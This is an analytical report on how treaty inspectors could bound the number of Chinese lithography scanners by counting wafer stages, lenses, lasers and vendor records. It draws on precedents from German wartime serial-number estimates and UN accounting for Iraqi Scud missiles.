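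Speed is a less reliable test than precision. At five wafers an hour, Raaijmakers's guess for China's first immersion machines, a scanner has about seven seconds for each exposure. The stage could then move at around 5 mm a second instead of 800, which would leave the controller far less vibration to suppress. A very good inspection stage might be enough. Inspectors should therefore count any stage with nanometre control that can hold a 300 mm wafer, even if it is too slow for a commercial scanner.

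A scanner with twin stages is not necessarily advanced. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:260* has them, but it uses i-line light and a numerical aperture of at most 0.35, so it cannot print dense lines narrower than about 260 nm.

Repairs also make stages harder to count. Technicians can replace a stage's coils, sensors or chuck (the plate that grips the wafer) separately, so a firm with enough spares could assemble an extra stage. Zhu reports that repairs of imported scanners already use Chinese-made chucks. ASML sells upgrades for machines already in use and had refurbished 100 Twinscans by 2021, according to Timings. If an upgrade includes a new stage, inspectors have to find out what happened to the old one.

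### What U-Precision disclosed

Beijing U-Precision Tech, or Huazhuo Jingke, grew out of the Tsinghua team. Zhu Yu, the professor who wrote the 2025 article, controlled 54% of its shares in 2021, and it owned 162 of its 198 patents jointly with the university, according to Finet. In June 2020 it applied to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. The application forced it to answer questions about its stages that a private supplier would normally avoid.

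U-Precision's first prospectus called the twin stage its core product. The Shanghai Stock Exchange asked why the prospectus gave such prominence to a business with so little revenue. The company relabelled the business "twin-stage modules and technology development", then admitted in response to a second round of questions that all the income came from technology development and none from selling modules, according to SMM's *Application for IPO related to lithography business incomplete*. SMEE was the only customer. The table combines figures from SMM and Finet, with the 2017 income estimated from percentages.

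| Year | Stage income, yuan | Share of revenue | Work for SMEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 15 million | 28.12% | U-Precision developed and made twin stages for 65 nm scanners |
| 2018 | 7.95 million | 9.28% | the same |
| 2019 | none | 0% | SMEE did not complete its acceptance |
| 2020 | 17.38 million | 11.42% | SMEE did not complete its acceptance |

Neither account gives the number of stages, and U-Precision's income is a poor guide to it. The company made the 65 nm stages while reporting only development income, so it could build stages without reporting any product sales. It also could not book income until SMEE accepted the work, so a finished stage could have been in SMEE's plant throughout 2019 without adding to that year's revenue. The 2020 income is puzzling, since the only customer had supposedly accepted nothing that year. It may have come from an older contract.

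Government grants make sales an even weaker guide. U-Precision received about 727 million yuan in grants from 2018 to 2020, twice its revenue, according to Finet's figures. With that much support it could build prototypes that no customer paid for. Inspectors would need to see its workshop records and those of the Tsinghua laboratory.

There is less evidence after 2020. Platonov and Zheng found a plan in the prospectus to produce the DWSi series, a twin stage for 28 nm immersion scanners, in 2021. In September of that year, U-Precision told the exchange that it could make twin stages in small batches. The listing committee approved the application that month, but the company never went on to register the share sale, according to Laoyaoba (2024), and withdrew the application in June 2024.

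Jiwei's *【IPO一线】上交所:终止对华卓精科科创板IPO审核* (2024) puts U-Precision's research spending in 2021 at 67.3 million yuan, or 20.48% of revenue. That implies revenue of about 329 million yuan, more than double the 2020 figure, in the year the company meant to start making immersion stages. Those stages may explain some of the growth, but Jiwei does not break revenue down by product, and the growth could have come entirely from inspection stages and other equipment.

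Zhu's article is better evidence that the stages reached working scanners. It describes trials of a stage for dry scanners on a chipmaker's production line, where engineers fixed hundreds of problems and raised uptime from under 50% to over 90%. Zhu has an obvious interest in the stage's success, but the figure is close to the 92% that SMEE claims for its dry scanners. U-Precision therefore probably supplies at least some of SMEE's twin stages now, although SMEE did not name the maker when it showed the platform in November 2026.

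### Stages that never leave the integrator

SMEE was selling machines long before U-Precision had any stage sales to report. Platonov and Zheng name SMIC, Hua Hong, GTA Semiconductor and the memory maker YMTC as the main buyers of SMEE's chipmaking machines, and by 2021 SMEE dominated China's market for packaging lithography. U-Precision may have supplied stages for a few development units, but SMEE must have built the rest itself or bought them elsewhere. An inspector who relied on U-Precision's stage sales in 2020 would have wrongly concluded that SMEE couldn't build any machines.

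Most of those machines were simple, and an immersion stage is much harder to make. But Aishengna has reportedly taken in teams from both SMEE and Yuliangsheng, so it may have people who can make one. If Aishengna makes its own stages, the integrator keeps the records of both scanners and stages. It could then omit a scanner and its two stages together, and the totals would still match.

ASML buys some of its stage hardware and makes some itself. Nikkei Asia lists the Dutch company VDL as the key supplier of the wafer stage in High-NA machines, while ASML's own team in Connecticut supplies the module that holds and moves the mask.

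### Counting the parts of a stage

Even an integrator that builds its own stages may buy some of the parts. Zhu describes several that were hard to obtain in China.

| Part | Chinese supply, according to Zhu | Drawback as a unit of count |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder grid | Tsinghua team developed the process | Scanners with interferometers need none |
| Stage mirror | Three firms succeeded out of four that tried | Scanners with grid encoders may need none |
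| Planar-motor coils | Tsinghua and U-Precision gave a partner the process and custom-built equipment | Scanners with linear motors need none |
| Ceramic body | Domestic firms, after a long Japanese monopoly | Twin-stage scanners need two |
| Chuck | Developed with material and machining firms | Wears out, and also goes into imported scanners |

The encoder grid is the most distinctive part. Some of the gratings are a metre across, nothing touches them in use, and few other products need anything similar. Powerful lasers and telescope instruments also use large gratings, but those normally have parallel lines, while an encoder grid has lines in two directions. However, a count of grids alone would miss any scanner built without them. ASML introduced immersion scanners in 2004, five years before Zhu's date for its first grids.

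Inspectors could close that gap by counting stage mirrors as well, since a scanner needs either grids or mirrors. If a country has grids for 20 scanners and mirrors for another 15, the safe limit is 35.

The coils may be easier to monitor. Demand for them was so small that the team had to create a supplier. Inspectors could put cameras on the custom-built equipment and check how many sets of coils it had produced. A hidden scanner could still use linear motors, though it would be somewhat slower.

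The stage that carries the mask is in some ways a better unit to count than any of these. A scanner needs only one, because the mask stays in place while the wafers change. The mask stage also has to move four times as fast as the wafer, and packaging steppers and inspection tools don't need a stage that does this. But if Chinese integrators make mask stages in-house, as ASML does, no independent supplier has a record of them, and inspectors would have to count them inside the integrator's plant.

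### How much stages add to lenses and lasers

In the earlier worked example, the lens limit was 28 scanners, so the 66 stages make no difference if the lens records are accurate. If the lens maker has cheated, the lasers still limit the country to 38 scanners. The stages would lower that limit to 33 only if inspectors could be sure that every scanner had two.

Counting bases could bring the limit back down to 33 scanners if the 66 stages came as 33 pairs, each on its own base, and inspectors could rule out extra bases. That is five fewer than the laser limit, a modest improvement for the work of monitoring another industry.

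Salvage makes stages even less likely to be the scarcest module, because an ASML immersion scanner taken apart for parts yields two stages but only one lens. Nikkei Asia's sources say Chinese companies often buy foreign chipmaking tools to study their subsystems, so some stages may already be in laboratories. An inspectorate with a limited budget should check lenses and lasers first, then stage bases, and do a full count of wafer stages last.

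## How supplier records compare with a vendor's sales and service records

Counting lasers, lenses and stages gives only the maximum number of scanners a country could have built. For imported scanners, inspectors have a much better starting point, the vendor's list of individual machines. The integrator of a domestic scanner presumably keeps a similar list, but the integrator may belong to the government that inspectors want to check.

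### The vendor's file on each scanner

A vendor that installs and services its own scanners has a file on each one, starting with the serial number, model, buyer, site and installation date. Its engineers add to the file whenever they upgrade the machine, service it or replace a part.

According to the *Financial performance* section of its annual report, ASML did so many field upgrades of one EUV model in 2025 that a substantial part of its EUV revenue moved from system sales to the category for installed machines. An analyst who counted only new machines would have missed the capacity those upgrades added.

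Serial numbers also prevent double counting. ASML (2026) reported sales of 300 new and 27 used lithography systems in 2025, and 380 new and 38 used in 2024. Adding up the annual sales would count a resold machine twice.

A sales record doesn't show where a scanner is now. SMIC bought an EUV machine that is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. Service visits are better evidence. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an expert who says ASML's machines need maintenance by the company about every six months. If an owner moved a scanner the day after a visit, ASML might not notice for nearly half a year. The gap is much shorter for EUV machines, which communicate continuously with the company.

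### What sales data revealed to Congress

In October 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on its 11-month investigation of chipmaking equipment. Five toolmakers gave the committee sales data for 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. ASML was the only scanner maker among them, so the data exclude Nikon and Canon. The table shows China's share of the machines ASML sold.

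| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The committee calculated these shares by dividing ASML's private figures for China by the worldwide totals in the company's annual report. Anyone can therefore estimate the private figures by multiplying the shares by those totals. *The Lithography Loophole* (American Enterprise Institute, April 2026) notes that ASML shipped 374 DUV machines in 2024, 129 of them immersion scanners, and estimates that Chinese buyers took close to 90 of the 129. The true number is almost certainly 90, because 89 would round to 69% and 91 to 71%, while the committee's share is 70%.

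The same method gives about 157 dry machines, for a total of 247 in one year. The AI Futures Project's figure of about 180 DUV machines imported from 2021 to 2024 therefore cannot include every type, and probably covers only immersion scanners. If so, all 180 contain lenses and lasers that would suit a domestic immersion scanner, and salvage is a bigger risk than if the machines were a mix of types.

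The committee also saw orders by model. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the more advanced NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero because of export restrictions. A lens count could not have revealed this shift, since all three models use lenses with the same numerical aperture of 1.35.

The sales data also identified the buyers. Eight Chinese companies were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers, and five of the eight were under US restrictions, including SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. But a buyer's name is weak evidence of how the machine will be used. The committee suspected that some chipmakers were buying NXT:1980i scanners for older processes and diverting them to advanced ones. It recommended that vendors fit location trackers and routinely inspect the fabs.

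Nobody audited the toolmakers' figures for the committee, which wrote in its report that it assumed they were accurate. That assumption is reasonable for a study of export policy, but a treaty inspectorate would have to check at least a sample of the machines.

### What the module makers write down

A 2026 ShanghaiTech University contract for custom electronics housings, unrelated to scanners, shows what paperwork a Chinese customer can demand from a maker of specialised equipment. The maker must supply quality tracking cards for the key parts before production. Before delivery, it must inspect everything and provide a factory acceptance report.

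A lens maker would need at least as much paperwork. Its tracking cards would record each element's polishing and coating, and its test reports would give the finished lens's serial number, aperture and remaining errors. If the lens failed, a rejection report should show whether the maker repaired it, stored it or destroyed it. A delivery note and an invoice would record when the lens left and who paid for it. These documents come from different departments, so inspectors can compare them. If 32 lenses passed testing and the accounts department invoiced 28, four should still be in the building.

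A supplier's records usually end when the integrator receives the module. The lens maker may never learn which scanner a lens went into, or which fab bought that scanner.

Laser makers can be an exception, because they often service their lasers after selling them. In 2003, Cymer was selling replacement parts and running a worldwide service organisation. Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse laser-life program covers 900 installed lithography light sources* describes a later contract that included round-the-clock remote monitoring and charged fabs by the number of wafers they produced. By 2015, Cymer's customers could also get software that recorded the laser's behaviour in real time for each exposure field (Photonics Online, 2015). A scanner exposes roughly 100 fields per wafer, so a log of a million exposures would represent about 10,000 wafer passes.

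A laser maker with contracts like these can tell which fab has each laser and how heavily the fab uses it. RSLaser may offer similar contracts, but it has published nothing about its service business.

### Five questions for inspectors

The table compares a foreign vendor's records of its own machines with the records of domestic module makers.

| Question | Vendor's records | Module makers' records |
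|---|---|---|
| How many scanners exist at most? | A limit on the vendor's own machines only | A limit on scanners from any builder that uses the counted modules |
| How many really exist? | A list of machines built and installed | Little evidence, since modules may be in storage |
| Where are they? | The installation site, updated at each service visit | Usually just the integrator's address |
| What can they print? | The model and its upgrades | The wavelength and aperture, but not the alignment or speed |
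| Do they still run? | Service visits, parts orders and sometimes live data | Some evidence from laser servicing, little from lenses or stages |

Module records are most useful for setting a maximum on the number of scanners, because a complete count of lenses includes those in undeclared scanners. ASML's records, however accurate, cover only its own machines.

Supplier records are poor evidence that a scanner exists, because a lens maker's involvement ends months before the machine prints its first wafer. The lens maker also has little reason to visit the fab afterwards, so inspectors who want to know where a domestic scanner is, or whether it still runs, will have to ask the integrator and the fab.

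The wavelength and aperture in module records help show what a scanner can print, if the records are specific enough. Cymer's 7000 series used one platform for both KrF and ArF lasers, according to its 2010 annual report, so a platform name alone would not identify the wavelength. Even a good lens doesn't guarantee a good scanner, because yield, alignment between layers, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers depend on the complete machine. JP Morgan analysts, quoted by The Straits Times when the news about Aishengna broke, said these are what count in mass production.

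The most useful document for a domestic fleet would combine both kinds of record. The integrator would declare each scanner's serial number and site, and the serial numbers of its laser, lens and stages. Inspectors could then pick a lens from the supplier's ledger and ask to see it in the declared scanner. With only a few dozen domestic machines, they could check every lens.

### Who owns the witnesses

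ASML keeps its records in the Netherlands, where a Chinese fab that hides a scanner cannot easily alter them. The records of a Chinese integrator and its suppliers are not protected in this way, and some of these firms are more closely linked than is apparent from their names.

Aishengna's two shareholders are Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust. SMEE, the older integrator, is affiliated with Shanghai Electric Group, according to industry sources cited by TrendForce. Inspectors therefore shouldn't treat SMEE and Aishengna as rivals that would expose each other's omissions.

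The connections in the group around Huawei are closer still. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that the toolmaker SiCarrier has subsidiaries that include Yuliangsheng, which developed the immersion scanner tested at SMIC, and ZETOP Technologies, which makes advanced optical equipment. The same person, Yu Hai, appears in the corporate records of both subsidiaries as a legal representative, manager or director. SiCarrier's owner, an investment company controlled by the city of Shenzhen, also owns three chipmakers. A scanner developer, an optics firm and three possible customers thus have a common owner. (ZETOP also belongs on the list of optics workshops that inspectors should visit.)

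Other module makers, such as U-Precision and RSLaser, have different owners. This offers some protection against a manager who falsifies one firm's books to hide a private sale, but very little against an order from the central government.

As an illustration, suppose three suppliers each have a 10% chance of falsifying their records, independently of one another. The chance that all three do so is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that the government orders all three to falsify their records, the chance that all three sets are false rises to about 5%. Checking a fourth or fifth domestic supplier would barely reduce that chance.

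A foreign vendor isn't always trusted either. In a series of meetings in spring 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. According to *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, ASML responded by circulating a document stating that 314 EUV machines were in operation worldwide, 26 had been decommissioned and none was in China. ASML added that it could detect any loss of connection and that customers could not move a machine without its help.

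ASML's list is about as complete as a vendor's records get, yet senior officials were still concerned. They told Bloomberg they had information that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV machines, including systems for transporting them, but declined to disclose any evidence. ASML denies having shipped China any EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. On the public evidence, ASML's account is much more convincing, but the company has a commercial interest in being believed, and nobody outside it seems to have checked the list.

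Inspectors could check ASML's records against those of Zeiss, which should have delivered at least 340 sets of projection mirrors for those machines (314 plus the 26 since decommissioned). They could ask Zeiss to account for any extra sets. ASML owns 24.9% of Zeiss SMT, so the two firms are not entirely independent, but they are separate companies in separate countries. Inspectors would also want to know what happened to the 26 decommissioned machines, because their mirrors may still be usable.

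### Records that imported parts leave abroad

Beijing doesn't control the sales records of any Japanese firms that supply Aishengna, and foreign governments can also hold records of exports that need a licence. The Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters in 2026 that all equipment, components and technology explicitly covered by its export rules need one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri).

Sales records for one imported module may be enough to limit how many scanners a country could have built. Suppose a country makes its own lenses and stages but imports all its immersion lasers, and foreign makers have sold it 12. If it had no other lasers available, it can have built at most 12 scanners, even if its lens and stage makers have falsified all their records. The limit still depends on catching indirect sales. The American Enterprise Institute warns that China could buy restricted components separately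 through other countries and assemble them at home. The laser makers' records would then show the wrong buyer. Inspectors would have to start from the makers' worldwide output and trace the lasers sold to every country, or at least to every suspicious middleman.

The count is therefore likely to be most reliable while China's scanner industry depends on imported parts, and less reliable as Chinese parts replace them. Five machines are planned for 2026, and foreign records could still cover much of what matters if reports that the industry uses critical Japanese parts are right.

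American policy may shorten the period in which Chinese scanners can be counted from foreign suppliers' records. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants the United States to restrict exports of components important for making chip equipment. It argues that this would slow Chinese toolmakers by forcing them to develop more parts themselves. If the restrictions worked, there would be fewer scanners to count, but they would contain fewer parts with records abroad.

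The proposed ban on servicing immersion machines in China would have a similar effect on imported scanners. Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* identifies the bill as the MATCH Act. CNAS expects China's fleet to degrade significantly within a year without maintenance. The ban would also end the visits that let ASML confirm where the machines are. An owner might then keep a scanner running with parts from other machines, years after ASML's last record of it.

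Negotiators who expect to need these records should ask the foreign firms now to preserve them. A list of the lasers, lenses and complete scanners that had reached China by 2026 would be useful for an opening inventory in 2030, even if the trade had stopped by then.

### What outsiders can find in public

An analyst without inspectors' access has to rely on company filings, tenders, announcements and trade statistics. These contain useful facts about individual firms and machines, but they are far too incomplete to support an upper bound on the number of scanners built.

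Annual reports usually give totals. ASML's *Strategic report* puts its 2025 sales at 535 systems, of which 327 were lithography machines. The other 208 were mostly tools for measuring and inspecting wafers. The report also mentions 5,100 suppliers but doesn't give the number of lenses or lasers they delivered.

A prospectus can reveal more, as U-Precision's answers to the Shanghai exchange did. But those disclosures stopped after the company abandoned its listing, and Aishengna has published nothing comparable.

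Tenders are better evidence of individual machines. According to Li's *SMEE wins China lithography order, yet ASML still controls advanced-node tools*, a notice on China's government procurement platform lists SMEE's contract for the SSC800/10 at 109 million yuan ($15.5 million). Published contracts can be more specific. Shanghai University's *8 英寸晶圆级集成电路先进节点工艺器件自动化测试设备的合同*, a contract for a chip-testing machine, lists the brand, model, quantity, price, delivery place and deadline. A scanner contract with the same details would give inspectors a specific machine to look for, though they would still have to confirm the delivery. The platform mainly covers government bodies and universities, so an analyst cannot expect to find SMIC's purchases there.

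Companies also announce their successes. In November 2025 AMIES, the packaging business that SMEE had spun off, said that its first 350 nm stepper, the AST6200, had passed its factory tests and shipped to a customer. The announcement, carried in SMM's *The First 350nm Stepper Lithography Machine from Core Micro Assembly Officially Shipped* (2025), doesn't name the customer. Firms have much more reason to publicise their first machine than later ones, so a tally of announcements would miss more machines as production grew.

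Chinese customs statistics list imported lithography machines by number, value and country of origin. The average value can help identify the type of machine. The American Enterprise Institute's estimate of $5–7 billion for about 90 immersion scanners works out at $56–78 million each, several times the price of SMEE's dry machine. Customs data are much less helpful for modules, because lenses and lasers share broad categories with goods unrelated to chips. The data also exclude scanners built and sold within China.

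### Trade secrets and sanctions

Module makers have good reasons to keep their records private. A competitor could learn how well a manufacturing process works from the number of rejected lenses, and could work out the factory's capacity and much of its cost from the time per lens. Wavefront maps and polishing logs, which are among the best evidence for inspectors, could help a competitor even more.

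Inspectors can limit what information leaves the factory. They need serial numbers, module types, test dates and destinations, but they can examine polishing logs on site without copying the process settings. They also need to be careful about what they publish. The House Select Committee on the CCP gave ASML's sales to China only as percentages, but outsiders could still work out the number of immersion scanners. Likewise, if an inspectorate announced an upper limit of 28 scanners and named lenses as the scarcest module, it would reveal how many lenses were available. It could instead round up and announce "at most 30", which would hide the exact total and still be a valid limit.

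Sanctions are a harder problem. The committee recommends that the US Commerce Department ask toolmakers, in confidence, which components are crucial, and then restrict exports of them. China would worry that a treaty inspectorate's list of Aishengna's foreign suppliers could be used for the same purpose, and so would a Japanese lens maker that stood to lose the business. A treaty could forbid inspectors to share supplier data with export-control agencies, but the inspectors would come from governments that run those agencies, and a company could not easily prove that an inspector had passed on its name.

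A cryptographic fingerprint would let a supplier delay some disclosures without being able to change its records undetected. Each month, the supplier would run its ledger and a secret random number through a standard mathematical function, then send inspectors the resulting short code. Inspectors couldn't learn the ledger's contents from the code, but if the supplier later changed an entry, the ledger would no longer produce the same code. If a dispute arose, inspectors could open the old ledgers and check them against their codes. They would still need cameras or site visits to find a lens that the supplier had never recorded.

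## Earlier counts by component: German tanks, Iraqi missiles and Iranian centrifuges

Governments have counted tanks, missiles and uranium centrifuges by their parts. In the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German production from the numbers stamped on captured equipment. UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s had a foreign supplier's serial numbers for the imported missiles, but had to rely on scrap metal and incomplete documents to count those made in Iraq. In Iran, inspectors monitored the production of centrifuge parts for five years, until the government cut off their access.

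### The marks on German tyres and tanks

Early in the war, Allied intelligence had little idea how much equipment Germany was making. According to Ruggles and Brodie's *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947), an analyst could find a secret report to support almost any output figure for a given factory, and usually chose whatever figure seemed reasonable.

In early 1943, a unit at the American embassy in London tried to estimate German production from the markings on captured equipment. It began with about 2,000 tyres from aircraft shot down over Britain and supply dumps captured in North Africa. Each tyre carried its maker's name, a serial number and two letters for the month and year. Makers used letters to hide a tyre's age from its buyer, but some of the codes were easy to break. Dunlop's letters for the twelve months spelled "Dunlop Arbeit" backwards. Once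 the analysts could date the tyres, they could work out a maker's output from the monthly rise in its serial numbers.

The analysts collected about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, many from captured log books and repair records, but gaps in the numbering made tanks harder to count. The German authorities gave each manufacturer bands of numbers and started a new block of 100 whenever the design changed, which left the end of the old block unused. Among the Mark II tanks in the sample, 42% had numbers in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last. The analysts used this pattern to estimate how full the blocks were, so that they would not count unused numbers as tanks.

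Gearboxes did not have this problem, because each type of tank used gearboxes from only one or two unbroken series. The analysts subtracted an estimate of the gearboxes used for repairs to get the number of tanks. One or two newly captured tanks were enough to update the estimate. By January 1945 the analysts knew how many Mark V (Panther) tanks Germany had made in November.

### Estimating a total from a few serial numbers

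Suppose a manufacturer numbers its products from 1 without gaps, and an analyst sees n of them at random. If the highest number seen is m, the standard estimate of the total is:

m + m/n − 1

For example, an analyst sees five scanners, numbered 3, 8, 12, 19 and 25. Twenty of the numbers up to 25 are missing, an average of four before each number seen. The analyst assumes there are about four more scanners above the highest number seen and estimates a total of 29. The formula gives the same answer, 25 + 5 − 1 = 29.

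The sample proves only that the manufacturer has made at least 25 scanners. If it had made 44, five picked at random would all be numbered 25 or lower slightly less than 5% of the time, so the analyst can't confidently rule out totals up to 43. Serial numbers therefore give a lower bound and a best estimate, which component totals cannot, but they don't give a firm upper bound.

Ruggles and Brodie don't print the formula, but one of their examples fits it closely. Shortly before D-Day, the Western Allies had only two Panthers to examine. Each had 48 wheels with rubber tyres, and each tyre carried its mould number. On one tank, about 20 tyres came from the same maker, and the highest mould number was 77. The analysts concluded that the maker had about 80 moulds, and the formula also gives 80 (77 + 3.85 − 1). They asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce, allowed for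 replacements, and estimated production at 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The true figure was 276. The close match probably involved some luck, since they had to assume that the moulds were running at full capacity, but a second calculation based on other types of tank gave a similar result.

### How accurate the estimates were

After the war, the analysts could compare their estimates with the records of the German armaments ministry.

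| Production | Estimate from markings | Other Allied estimates | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks per month, June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| Tanks per month, June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| Tanks per month, August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |
| Tyres per month, early 1943 | 175,500 | 900,000 to 1.2 million | 186,100 (average for 1943) |
| Trucks, 1942 | 97,300 | about 200,000 | 79,827 |

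The estimates from markings were far better than the alternatives, but some were still wrong by more than a fifth. The worst errors came from problems that could also affect a scanner count.

The V-1 flying bomb's system of assembly numbers was so complicated that the analysts instead counted components such as fuel controls. They estimated that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The real number was probably no more than 6,000, because the factories had run short of sheet metal and could not assemble bombs as fast as they made the other parts. The estimate was valid only as an upper bound, because the analysts had not counted the scarcest component. They could see that Germany was launching far fewer bombs than they had estimated it was making, but they did not find out why until later.

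Their first report on the V-2 rocket had the opposite fault, giving a minimum of 670 when Germany had made 1,900, because the rockets used up in tests had been numbered in a separate series. The later reports covered only the main series and were never wrong by more than 17%, although the largest sample was 25 rockets. Chinese integrators may well number their prototypes separately too, in which case an analyst who saw only production scanners would miss the prototypes.

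Estimates of the production of assault guns, which were built on tank chassis, were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943. The errors arose because the people collecting the data preferred tanks (one had a reputation for being "Panther-happy") and recorded no markings for many types of assault gun.

### Could serial numbers on scanners work the same way?

The formula depends on random sampling. Neither side chose which German tanks broke down or were captured. Even in the tyre sample, though, aircraft tyres made up almost 60% of the total, compared with 15% of German production, because so many came from aircraft shot down over Britain. The analysts had to treat them separately. The bias would be worse with scanners, because a government decides which fabs visitors see and a hidden scanner would never be in the sample.

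But a hidden scanner may leave a gap in the serial numbers. Suppose a country declares 20 scanners, and inspectors find that their lenses are numbered from 1 to 24 with four numbers missing. The inspectors can ask where the other four lenses are without seeing the lens maker's ledger. To avoid the question, the country would need the lens maker to give the hidden lenses numbers from outside the series.

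A treaty would also give manufacturers a reason to change their numbering. German firms numbered their products to trace faults and manage spare parts, and they kept doing so after 1940, when the authorities replaced makers' names on tanks with codes. Some firms hid their identity carelessly, such as Krupp's plant in Magdeburg, which filed its name off its old nameplates and stamped the code in its place. A lens maker also needs to trace faults, but with only a few dozen lenses it could give each one a random code and keep a private list. Numbers recorded before treaty negotiations began would be better evidence, so photographs of nameplates taken in 2026 could be useful later.

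The formula is less accurate for scanners because there are so few of them. If a manufacturer has made 1,000 tanks and an analyst sees 20, the typical error is about 47 tanks, or 5%. If an integrator has made five scanners and the analyst sees two, the typical error is 1.5 scanners, or 30%. Inspectors with access could visit all five, so the formula would mainly help outsiders who see a few machines in photographs or at customers' sites.

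Dates on the parts may be more useful to inspectors than serial numbers. The Allied analysts used these dates to estimate when a factory had assembled a tank. If a tank captured in December 1944 had parts dated from June to October, for example, the factory had probably assembled it in November. Inspectors could use the same method to check a claim that a scanner existed before the baseline date. If its lens, laser and stages are all dated after the baseline, either the claim is false or the owner has replaced every major module.

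### Accounting for Iraq's imported Scuds

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range over 150 km. It created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to verify what Iraq declared and oversee the destruction of the missiles. Most of the missiles were Scuds, a Soviet design with a range of about 300 km, and Iraq had modified many of them to fly about 650 km.

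Iraq declared that it had imported 819 Scuds. UNSCOM found only one supplier, which provided its delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other components. Inspectors then drew up a "material balance" comparing the missiles Iraq had acquired with those it had fired or destroyed. The table is based on UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999).

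| What Iraq said happened | Missiles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 | Iraqi documents, with independent data on some firings |
| Used in tests and development | 69 | Iraqi documents, with independent data on a number of tests |
| Fired in the 1991 Gulf War | 93 | Iraqi documents, with independent data on nearly all firings |
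| Destroyed under UN supervision in 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
| Destroyed by Iraq in secret in 1991 | 85 | Inspectors dug up the remains of 83 engines |

In November 1997, UNSCOM's commissioners said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 Scuds were "effectively accounted for". Inspectors had physical evidence for only 131 of them: 48 whose destruction they watched and 83 whose engines they found. Deducting only those would have left 688 Scuds that Iraq might still have, a valid but implausibly high upper bound. They accepted paper evidence for the rest, which was reasonable but left room for doubt. In March 2003, UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC (2003), questioned whether Iraq had used 14 valuable Scuds as targets in a missile-interception project.

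A scanner count should depend less on documents than the count of Iraqi missiles did. Iraq could not show inspectors the missiles it had fired at Tehran, but a scanner stays in one place for years, so an honest owner can nearly always show them the machine or its remains. A treaty could reasonably demand physical evidence for every scanner deducted from the count.

It also helped inspectors to have a supplier outside Iraq's control, as ASML would be for imported scanners. Serial numbers could also correct Iraq's own records. The Iraq Survey Group's *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question* describes one such case, recorded in papers that investigators recovered after the 2003 invasion. Iraqi records listed one engine as flown in a December 1990 test, but its remains were among the missiles Iraq had destroyed, and forensic tests indicated that it had never been fired. Engineers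 had apparently put a different engine in the test missile. Fabs also swap lasers between scanners, so inspectors should read the serial number on each laser instead of relying on the scanner's file.

### Iraq's home-made missiles

Iraq also tried to build its own version of the Scud. In 1988 it told its factories to plan for 1,000, but it maintained that it had not completed any working missiles by January 1991. No foreign vendor had a list of finished missiles of this type.

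Inspectors first considered every major missile part. They gave up on airframes because Iraq had too many ways of obtaining them and had destroyed them in ways that left little to count. They chose engines and the gyroscopes that keep a missile on course, reasoning that gaps elsewhere would matter much less if they could account for these two. Inspectors who concentrated on a scanner's lenses and lasers would be making the same choice.

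For engines, UNSCOM tracked two main components:

- Combustion chambers with nozzles. Iraq said it had made about 80 and rejected 54 to 57 of them. It had used 16 in tests, and 7 to 10 more were good enough to use.
- Turbopumps, which feed fuel into the chamber. Iraq said it could not make these. It had ordered 305 from a foreign supplier and received about 35 before the war.

If each engine needed one pump and one chamber, the 35 pumps would have limited Iraq to 35 home-made engines, however many chambers it had. Iraq said it had used 14 pumps in tests, which would leave 21. But UNSCOM could not verify ten of those 14, and documents showed that some pumps had arrived six months after Iraq claimed to have first used them, so the safe limit was still 35. UNSCOM got the pump figures directly from the supplier, so it did not have to rely on Iraq's honesty, but the limit would hold only if Iraq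 had no second supplier and took no pumps from its imported Scuds. UNSCOM said it had been unable to verify all of Iraq's foreign supplies of engine components.

UNSCOM came closest to the count proposed for scanners when it investigated another weapon, the R-400 aerial bomb. Iraq said it had made 1,550 of these bombs and destroyed more than 1,000 itself, but inspectors could not account for about 500 because too little was left. They asked Iraq what had happened to the bombs' parachute tail sections, because accounting for the tails would let them verify the maximum number of bombs Iraq could have made. Iraq provided the information, but UNSCOM left the country in December 1998 with field checks still to do, so nobody knows how well the method would have worked.

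### Scrap that nobody could count

The engine count failed mainly because Iraq had destroyed the evidence. Iraq said it had blown up or melted almost all its engine components in 1991 and 1992, with no inspectors present. When inspectors dug at the declared sites and found too little, Iraq said it had dug up most of the missing parts and melted them. When there was too little melted metal, it said it had thrown the rest into rivers.

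By 1998 UNSCOM had given up counting components and was weighing scrap instead. Iraq had declared that it destroyed about 108 tonnes of engine parts and tools. It presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes, but only 24 showed traces of parts for engine production, and inspectors found evidence of just three turbopumps. The foundries had been melting other things at the same time, so the total weight was weak evidence of how much engine material Iraq had destroyed.

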